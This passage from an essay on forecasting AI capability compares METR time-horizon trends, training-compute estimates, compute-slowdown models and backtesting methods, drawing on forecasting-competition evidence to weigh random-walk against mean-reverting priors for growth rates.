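In a later post, Hilton describes recent progress in mathematics that may count against his position. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had noticed that the problems AI could solve took human mathematicians about five seconds at first, then a minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes in successive years. That is roughly tenfold growth, or 3.3 doublings, a year. Brown extended the trend and expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem with a million-dollar prize, in perhaps 2028, but he says it happened much sooner.

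Some mathematicians spend thousands of hours on a single problem. Going from 100 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about ten doublings, or three years at the earlier pace. Hilton writes that a careful study confirming such a jump would be substantial evidence against his argument and would change how soon he expects AI to surpass humans in other fields.

Nobody has done that study yet, and the comparison has several weaknesses. The solved open problems are the ones companies chose to announce, so they may be unusually easy for AI or lucky successes among many attempts, while time horizons come from a fixed set of tasks. The newer results may also have used far more computing power per problem. Hilton notes that Epoch's index of mathematical ability did not accelerate over the same period, so he doubts that AI's contribution to its own development was a major cause.

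## Forecasting compute, and capability from compute

Some forecasters start with what goes into AI models instead of what the models can do. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. If compute drives capability, a forecast of compute can supply the long-run rate that a handful of time horizons cannot. But the compute record is also short and noisy, so forecasting compute requires a prior too.

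### Three training runs

The following estimates come from Epoch AI. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Release | Operations | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute grew about fivefold (2.3 doublings) a year. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, it grew by only 9 percent in five months, equivalent to a factor of 1.2 (0.3 doublings) a year. Over the whole period, it grew about fourfold a year.

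If the growth rate follows a random walk starting from the rate between the last two data points, the forecast is near-stagnation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a long-run rate of fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. If the rate reverts to that value, growth recovers. Mean reversion therefore raises this forecast, whereas it lowered the forecast of time horizons, which had recently been growing faster than their long-run rate.

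The table starts from Grok 4 and uses a reversion speed of 0.5 a year. In the last column, the level itself reverts at that speed to a line that starts at GPT-4 and rises fivefold a year. Grok 4 is at 57 percent of the line's value. The figures are in units of 10²⁶ operations and only illustrate the method.

| Date | Random-walk rate | Mean-reverting rate | Mean-reverting level |
|---|---|---|---|
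| July 2026 | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| July 2027 | 8 | 21 | 180 |
| July 2028 | 10 | 71 | 970 |

By 2028, the choice between a reverting rate and a reverting level matters even more than the choice between a reverting rate and a random walk. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. The random-walk forecast reaches that threshold in late 2028, and the reverting-rate forecast in autumn 2026.

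In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. An unofficial guess from June 2026 for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If that is right, compute grew faster than either rate forecast but did not return to the old trend line.

The forecast of near-stagnation also depends on how the errors in the three estimates are related. If each has an independent error of half a doubling and the rate volatility q is 1, a random-walk prior gives a current rate of 1.8 doublings a year, because it treats most of the slowdown as noise. But the errors for the two Grok models are unlikely to be independent. Epoch AI derived its figure for Grok 4 from Grok 3's training resources and an assumption about how much xAI scaled them up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If the two estimates share an error of half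 a doubling and have separate errors of only a tenth of a doubling, the current rate is 0.5 doublings a year.

The scale-up assumption matters a great deal. If Grok 4 used 50 percent more compute than Epoch AI estimates, and the Grok 3 figure is right, compute grew 3.5-fold a year between the two models.

### Missing figures and changing definitions

Most leading companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ operations, but gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimates for the closed models of 2026 are even scarcer. The frontier models with compute estimates therefore come largely from companies that reveal something about their hardware.

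Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 1.1 doublings. Better algorithms also let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so the method increasingly overestimates how much they used, and a series of such estimates would grow too fast. Using these estimates to forecast capability is also partly circular, because they are derived from benchmark scores, which are themselves used to measure capability.

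For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay whose estimate is based on the likely number of chips, suggests about 3 × 10²⁶. These estimates differ by 2.2 doublings, or about a year of growth at the long-run rate.

What counts as training compute has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the *post-training* that follows. New methods for training models to reason then let developers match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training by doing more post-training.

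Suppose that post-training uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites. After eight months, post-training has grown a hundredfold and uses as much compute as pre-training, but total compute has only doubled. Keeping up this pace for another four months would require total compute to grow more than fivefold, so the pace has to slow soon. Epoch AI expects companies to return to larger training runs at that point, though perhaps not for long.

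OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The largest runs don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster predicting capability therefore has to choose between the largest run, the best model's run and total research compute, which have grown at very different rates.

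### Deriving the long-run rate from inputs

A forecaster can set the long-run rate m from knowledge of spending and chips instead of the historical average. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of a leading training system grows 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 3.55-fold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, $770 billion is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops growing, computing power grows only about 1.4-fold a year.

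By the essay's estimate, a $140 billion system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The table's forecast with a mean-reverting level implies about twice that many by July 2028, which makes it hard to believe.

Other limits could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and runs cannot get longer indefinitely. The supply of chips is another limit. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if they acquired all of it, their compute could outgrow the world total only by a further factor of three to five.

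| Assumption | Growth a year | m (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2020 continues | 5 times | 2.3 |
| The same, but runs stop getting longer | 2.9 times | 1.5 |
| Runs grow in line with chip sales | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| Spending stops growing, but chip production still rises | 1.56 times | 0.6 |
| Only computing power per dollar improves | 1.4 times | 0.5 |

The fourth row comes from a commenter on the essay, who starts from chip production and assumes it will still grow 1.3-fold a year. A forecaster might use an m of 2.3 until about 2028 and a much lower value afterwards, but could not infer that change from a statistical fit to three past training runs.

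### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the growth of compute to the growth of METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C).

In the second, better algorithms come from experiments that use an amount of compute E, and improvements get harder to find as A rises:

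growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β.

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

The growth rate of A settles down when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, because their ratio then stays the same. This happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

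If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues take as given that both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Since λ and β are constants, γ must then have been constant too, which makes the two growth rates proportional. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. With their estimates of 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, each doubling of research compute adds 0.89 doublings to the horizon. That roughly agrees with OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

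Two straight-line trends don't show that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow steadily have a constant ratio of growth rates. The causal claim therefore depends on the equations. To test part of that claim, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are nearly the same within each family. A single slope between log compute and log horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizon rises less steeply for the largest models.

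### What a slowdown does to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, a 50 percent horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

More distant milestones suffer longer delays because more of the path lies in the slow period. If growth falls to a share s of its old rate at date T₀, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at date T is late by

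(T − T₀) × (1/s − 1).

If the growth rate halves, a milestone originally due one year after the slowdown is delayed by one year, and a milestone originally due five years after the slowdown is delayed by five.

The length of the delay depends on details of the model. The two families provide weak evidence that γ declines as models get larger. If it does, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps growing, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

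Algorithmic progress would also take time to respond to slower growth in compute. In the second equation, the growth rate of A reverts toward a long-run value set by the growth of experimental compute. If λ and β are both 1 and the growth of experimental compute drops from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, half of the gap between the growth rate of A and its new long-run value closes in about eight months, and half of the remainder in another year. Whitfill and colleagues leave this lag out because they consider it short. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its pace.

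The most important condition is that no *software-only singularity* occurs, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without growth in compute. The model rules this out by assuming that experimental compute, not research labour, limits progress. If AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of experiments, the horizon could grow faster even as compute growth slowed.

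Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds such an acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. It requires two returns to research to be above one. The estimate is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) for AI's ability to perform more kinds of research task, and only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for its efficiency at tasks it can already perform. Tadepalli leaves out the limit on experiments that Whitfill and colleagues assume, so the 49 percent is not the probability that they are wrong. The results still make it risky to apply the slowdown model to the 2030s without a second scenario.

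### The case for a straight line in time

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also forecasts from inputs. It converts the trend of horizons over time into a trend over effective compute and extrapolates that trend. Some forecasters think this is a mistake, and that a straight line in calendar time will predict better until investment collapses or AI greatly speeds up research.

Their main example is semiconductors. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In an informal comparison with data up to 2010, calendar years fitted this progress slightly better than the industry's cumulative investment did, and much better than its yearly revenue and investment. A forecaster in 1990 who relied on those yearly figures would probably have done worse than one who just extended the past trend over time.

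One possible reason is that technical progress requires steps that take time whatever the budget. Chipmakers now print their smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography. Researchers demonstrated an early form of it in 1986, but making it work at scale took decades of engineering. Several effects may also cancel out. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but better chips help engineers design the next ones.

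One objection is that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. The comparison also ends at about the point where Moore's original law stopped holding. After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have predicted better, although the argument's proponent suspects that investment slowed because the law was failing. Another objection is that chips improve as manufacturers gain experience, whereas the time horizon depends on the scale of training, so effective compute may be the right variable for the time horizon but not for chips. A fit to past data from a single industry is also weak evidence for a general rule.

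More systematic evidence doesn't favour either side much. When Lafond and colleagues tested experience curves against exponential trends, the errors of the two methods usually had the same sign and a similar size. Experience curves, which forecast from production, were slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few cases there. Production also grew so steadily that the two methods' forecasts could rarely differ much.

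### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The clearest test would be a period in which compute growth slows while the tasks can still measure the horizon. If the horizon has been growing by 1.9 doublings a year and the growth rate of research compute halves, a straight line in time still predicts 1.9 doublings a year, while the slowdown model predicts 0.95. Without any lag, the forecasts differ by one doubling after about a year, which is twice the typical measurement error. A lag of a year or two in algorithmic progress would delay the result by about that long.

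Recent data already count against a strict version of either method. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power per dollar at 1.49-fold a year. If that rate held while OpenAI's research spending rose from $5 billion to $9 billion in a year, its research compute grew about 2.7-fold, or 1.4 doublings. Proportional growth would then give 1.3 doublings of the horizon a year, and the straight line from 2019 gives 1.9, but METR's trend since 2024 is 4.1. The spending figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Reasoning training probably explains much of it, because it raised the return on compute in a way that neither method predicted.

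Comparing companies could provide evidence sooner than waiting for a general slowdown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers. If inputs matter most, horizons should grow fastest at the developers whose research compute grows fastest, whereas if calendar time matters most, they should grow at about the same pace everywhere. Companies copy each other's methods, though, which would make their progress look similar even if compute were the main cause.

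## Testing the forecasts on later data

A forecaster can hide the later part of the record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the hidden data. This tests the method without waiting years for new data.

### Why a close fit is not enough

A straight line is a quadratic with no bend, so the best quadratic always fits a series at least as well as the best line, whichever of them forecasts better. For the five time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the points are typically 0.27 doublings from the line and 0.22 from the quadratic.

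A stricter test is to leave single points out of the record and predict them, much as Moss did with task results. But most of those points have neighbours on both sides, which makes them easier to predict than the future. Take three levels a year apart, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let D = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃. If a forecaster hides the middle level and guesses the average of the other two, the error is D/2. If the forecaster instead hides the last level and extends the line through the first two, the error is D, twice as large.

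The forecast error grows with distance past the end of the data. If the measurements are exact and the rate follows a random walk with a volatility q of 1, the standard deviation of the error is 0.4 doublings for the hidden middle point, 0.8 one year past the end of the data and 3.5 three years past it.

An *expanding-window test* measures errors of the last two kinds. The forecaster fits a curve to the data up to some date, predicts the later data, then moves the date forward and repeats. The next table shows the results for the example series as the measured level minus the predicted level, in doublings, so a positive number means the forecast was too low.

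| Models fitted | Model predicted | No growth | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3 | GPT-5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The quadratic passes exactly through the first three points and then overestimates the GPT-5 result by a factor of 3.4. Its *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared error, is 1.1 doublings, compared with 0.5 for the line and 0.9 for the no-growth forecast. But the quadratic predicts Opus 4.6 best, and three tests are too few to rank the methods.

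### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI ran a larger test of this kind in April 2026 to find out whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four measures of capability. Two were existing measures, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI built the other two from detailed test results, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow external tools.

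Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Constant before and after the break |
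| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b × exp(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

It also selected the data points in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model, and the second kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record-setting models into a daily series, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. Drawing a line keeps a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress.

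The first window for time horizons ended in January 2024, and those for the other measures ended between June 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI used each window to predict all later points, then added one observation to form the next window. The main score, which it chose in advance, was the root-mean-square error over the six months after the fitted data ended.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for time horizons, the ECI and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of selecting points.

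Epoch AI tested the rankings by repeatedly dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the daily series, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split on each of the three measures. The test therefore supports a speed-up but doesn't determine the current rate. It also leaves the long-run forecast very uncertain, because the split implies a constant rate from now on, while the hyperbola implies a rate that becomes infinite at a finite date.

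The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which makes it easy to train models with reinforcement learning. WeirdML's tight limits are unlike the conditions that developers have trained models for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up there would be hard to detect.

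With expanding windows, each curve is fitted without later scores, but the choice of which curves to test can still reflect hindsight. Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well when it included the reasoning split, whereas a forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

The study also provides little evidence on whether the faster pace will last. None of the eight curves has a rate that rises and then gradually falls back, as it would under mean reversion. Six months is a short time to detect the difference, since in the worked case with METR's doubling times, the forecasts from a random-walk rate and a mean-reverting rate were only 0.13 doublings apart by then.

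### Detecting a speed-up early

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues asked how soon a forecaster could notice a new acceleration. The paper describes the method behind the ECI, which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The formula has the same form as Moss's item response model but applies to average benchmark scores instead of results on single tasks. To look for an acceleration, the researchers fit a line with one break to the capabilities of frontier models and estimated the date of the break from the data. They flagged an acceleration if the slope after the break was more than twice the slope before it.

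Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. When all models doubled their pace and the noise was moderate, the method raised an alarm within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. In simulations without acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record.

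With so many false alarms, one alarm should change a forecast only moderately. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 20 percent probability to a recent doubling of the pace, and that the method would catch 90 percent of real ones. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.37.

The probability of an acceleration nearly doubles, but it is still more likely that there was none. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

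In the real data, they found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units per year before the break and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95, so the method would have narrowly failed to raise an alarm. The break comes several months before the first reasoning models, which doesn't quite match Epoch AI's explanation, although the date of a break is hard to estimate. The two analyses are not independent, because the ECI relies on the same method and much of the same benchmark data.

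Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as of the start of September 2024, and their forecast for the next year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose that date as a hard test because it was just before reasoning models appeared. The apparent size of the miss depends on the scale, since by their conversion a miss of 0.1 capability units would correspond to a factor of about 1.4 in the time horizon.

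### One new model as a test

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so it is a simple test of the two priors on the rate. The forecasts below start from METR's January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and use the same parameters as before: a current rate of 4.12 doublings a year, a long-run rate of 1.86 and a reversion speed k of 0.5.

| Prior | Expected growth (doublings) | Predicted horizon | METR's figure | Miss (doublings) |
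|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk rate | 0.82 | 566 minutes | 719 minutes | 0.34 |
| Mean-reverting rate | 0.80 | 558 minutes | 719 minutes | 0.37 |

Both forecasts are too low by about a third of a doubling, and they differ by only 0.02 doublings. If each measured horizon has an independent error of half a doubling, METR's figure is 1.6 percent more probable under the random-walk rate. A forecaster who began with even odds would end at 50.4 to 49.6 in favor of the random-walk rate. Allowing for random shocks to the rate would bring the odds closer to even.

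The two models share part of their error, but even a correlation of one half raises the 1.6 percent to only 3 percent, so the test is still almost useless for choosing between the priors. With independent errors, it would take about 4,800 separate tests like this one to expect odds of ten to one.

METR's March 2026 correction also came between the two measurements. If it lowered the Opus 4.5 measurement by the full 20 percent, the two forecasts would fall to 453 and 446 minutes, and both would miss by about 0.7 doublings.

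The result is similar with uncorrected figures for both models. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the original estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. Both forecasts are a little over nine hours, which is about 0.6 doublings below the estimate but well inside the interval.

Other choices affect these forecasts far more than mean reversion does. The straight line fitted to the five earlier models predicts 424 minutes, mostly because its rate is 2.4 doublings a year instead of 4.12. Even the change of task set in January raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. That increase is 0.15 doublings, about seven times the gap between the two priors' forecasts.

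Shocks to the rate limit how much a longer wait helps. After two years, the expected levels differ by 1.67 doublings. If measurement error were the only noise, one new model would typically give odds of about 16 to 1 between the two forecasts. But with a q of 1, shocks to the rate would by then add about five times as much variance as measurement error does. If both forecasts included that added variance, the typical odds would be only about 3 to 2.

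### What forecasting competitions found

A single AI series provides so few tests that evidence from other fields is useful. Farmer and Lafond's pooled forecasts of technology costs are one example. The M competitions, started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, compare methods on large collections of series whose latest values the organisers hold back.

In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and linear trends on the 1,001 series from an early forecasting competition. Over all horizons, the mean error was 16.2 percent for the damped trend and 18.1 percent for the linear one. The median errors were closer, at 8.4 and 8.8 percent, so damping seems to have helped mainly by preventing large misses.

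The benefit of damping depended on the kind of series. In a subset of 111 series, the best-fitting model damped the trend in more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were erratic, and damping made the forecasts more accurate. The subset contained only 20 yearly series, most of which had strong trends. The best-fitting model damped the trend in only about 20 percent of these, and the two methods were about equally accurate.

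Damping every trend regardless of its strength can lead to large errors. A commercial system by Lewandowski did this and generally had the lowest median errors, but some of its errors were extremely large. Its long-range forecasts fell well below the actual values of series with strong trends.

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. The best fit involved damping in 84 percent of the series when the starting trend came from the first five observations, and in 70 percent when it came from all of them. For yearly series, their results sum to 71 and 57 percent. Whether a series seems to need damping therefore depends partly on which observations are used to set the starting trend.

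The damping factor φ can be interpreted as the probability that the current slope continues into the next period rather than changing suddenly. With a φ of 0.9, a slope lasts ten periods on average. This model is close to the break prior, so the success of damped forecasts isn't evidence that rates change gradually.

The fourth competition had 100,000 series, 23,000 of them yearly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put "dampen trends/growth rates" first in their list of principles. One of their methods halves a series' average growth and corrects for the latest error. On yearly data, it generally beat both a no-growth forecast and the Theta method, which had won the third competition. The Theta method also halves the trend, so beating it does not show that halving a trend works better than using the full trend. When Castle and colleagues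 moved the end of the data forward a year at a time, the ranking of the methods sometimes changed, and they warn against claiming success from a single sample.

These series are longer than the AI data, with at least 13 yearly observations in the fourth competition and 14 in the third, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, considers it risky to extrapolate from fewer than five observations, and the example series has only five or six.

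The competition series also grow much more slowly relative to their noise. Castle and colleagues could imitate the yearly series with simulated data that had growth of about 3 percent a year and yearly shocks of about 6 percent. In the example series, the time horizon grows by 2.4 doublings a year, and the typical measurement error is half a doubling. Halving the trend would lower a six-year forecast for the simulated series by about 9 percent, but would lower a one-year forecast of the time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

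The 1985 study extended trends in ordinary units, where a straight line already implies that percentage growth slows, so damping is a weaker assumption there than on a log scale. The competition results are a reason for caution about erratic trends and distant dates, but they are little help in choosing k for AI.

Armstrong also reviewed eight studies of forecasts that allow for acceleration. Allowing for it improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five, although none of the studies focused on situations where one would expect acceleration to help. He thinks it might be reasonable for short-term forecasts with good data and a good causal explanation. Reasoning training may explain the recent speed-up in AI, but that alone doesn't justify forecasting years of continued acceleration.

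### Scoring a forecast of the rate

Nobody can score a forecast of the rate unless the forecaster fixes the window in advance. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which could refer to many different periods. A testable version would be that the best measured 50 percent horizon will double fewer than 2.5 times between 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028. This threshold is about halfway between the post's faster and slower rates. The forecast should also name the data source and require the same task set and method for both dates.

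The window determines how much the test can show about the prior. The next table continues the example with a current rate of 4.12.

| Window | Average rate, random walk | Average rate, mean reversion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.12 | 3.64 | 0.48 |
| Second year | 4.12 | 2.94 | 1.18 |
| Third year | 4.12 | 2.51 | 1.61 |

If the measurements at the start and end of a year have independent errors of half a doubling each, the rate measured over that year has an error of 0.71 doublings a year. The priors' forecasts of the rate differ by less than this error in the first year and by more than twice this error in the third.

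A score should cover the interval as well as the central forecast. The fourth M competition did this, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) describe in *The M4 Competition*. For a 95 percent interval, apart from a scaling factor,

score = width of the interval + 40 × distance of the result outside it,

and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 1 to 5 doublings a year and another gives 3 to 4. If the measured rate is 3.5, their scores are 4 and 1. If it is 4.2, the first score is still 4, but the second rises to 9. On average, forecasters get the best score by reporting the interval they actually believe, so the formula rewards neither false precision nor excessive caution.

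Forecast intervals should also include measurement error. Armstrong describes an example by Alonso in which the estimate of a population is within 1 percent of the truth and the forecaster knows exactly how the population changes. The forecast of the change over two periods still has an interval of plus or minus 37 percent, because an error that is small relative to the population can be large relative to the change.

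For time horizons, a forecaster who is 95 percent sure that the true rate over the next year will be between 2 and 4 doublings a year should give an interval of about 1.3 to 4.7 for the measured rate, to allow for measurement error. Over three months, measurement error alone has a standard deviation of 2.8 doublings a year, so a single quarter's growth is of little use for scoring a forecast.

Overlapping windows don't count as separate tests. Three years of monthly data contain 25 twelve-month windows, but neighbouring windows share 11 months, and at most three don't overlap. Expanding-window tests have the same problem. Opus 4.6 was 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8 doublings above the straight-line forecasts based on the first three, four and five models, respectively, but these three errors mostly reflect the same surprise.

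Even windows that share only an endpoint do not give fully independent measurements of growth. If the measurement at that point is half a doubling too high, it adds half a doubling to the growth before it and subtracts the same amount from the growth after it. With one-year windows, a constant rate would then appear to be one doubling per year lower in the second window than in the first. If the errors in the three measurements are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the errors in the two measured changes are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. These have a correlation of −0.5 if the three measurement errors are independent and have equal variance. Measured rates will therefore tend to look mean-reverting even if the true rate is constant.
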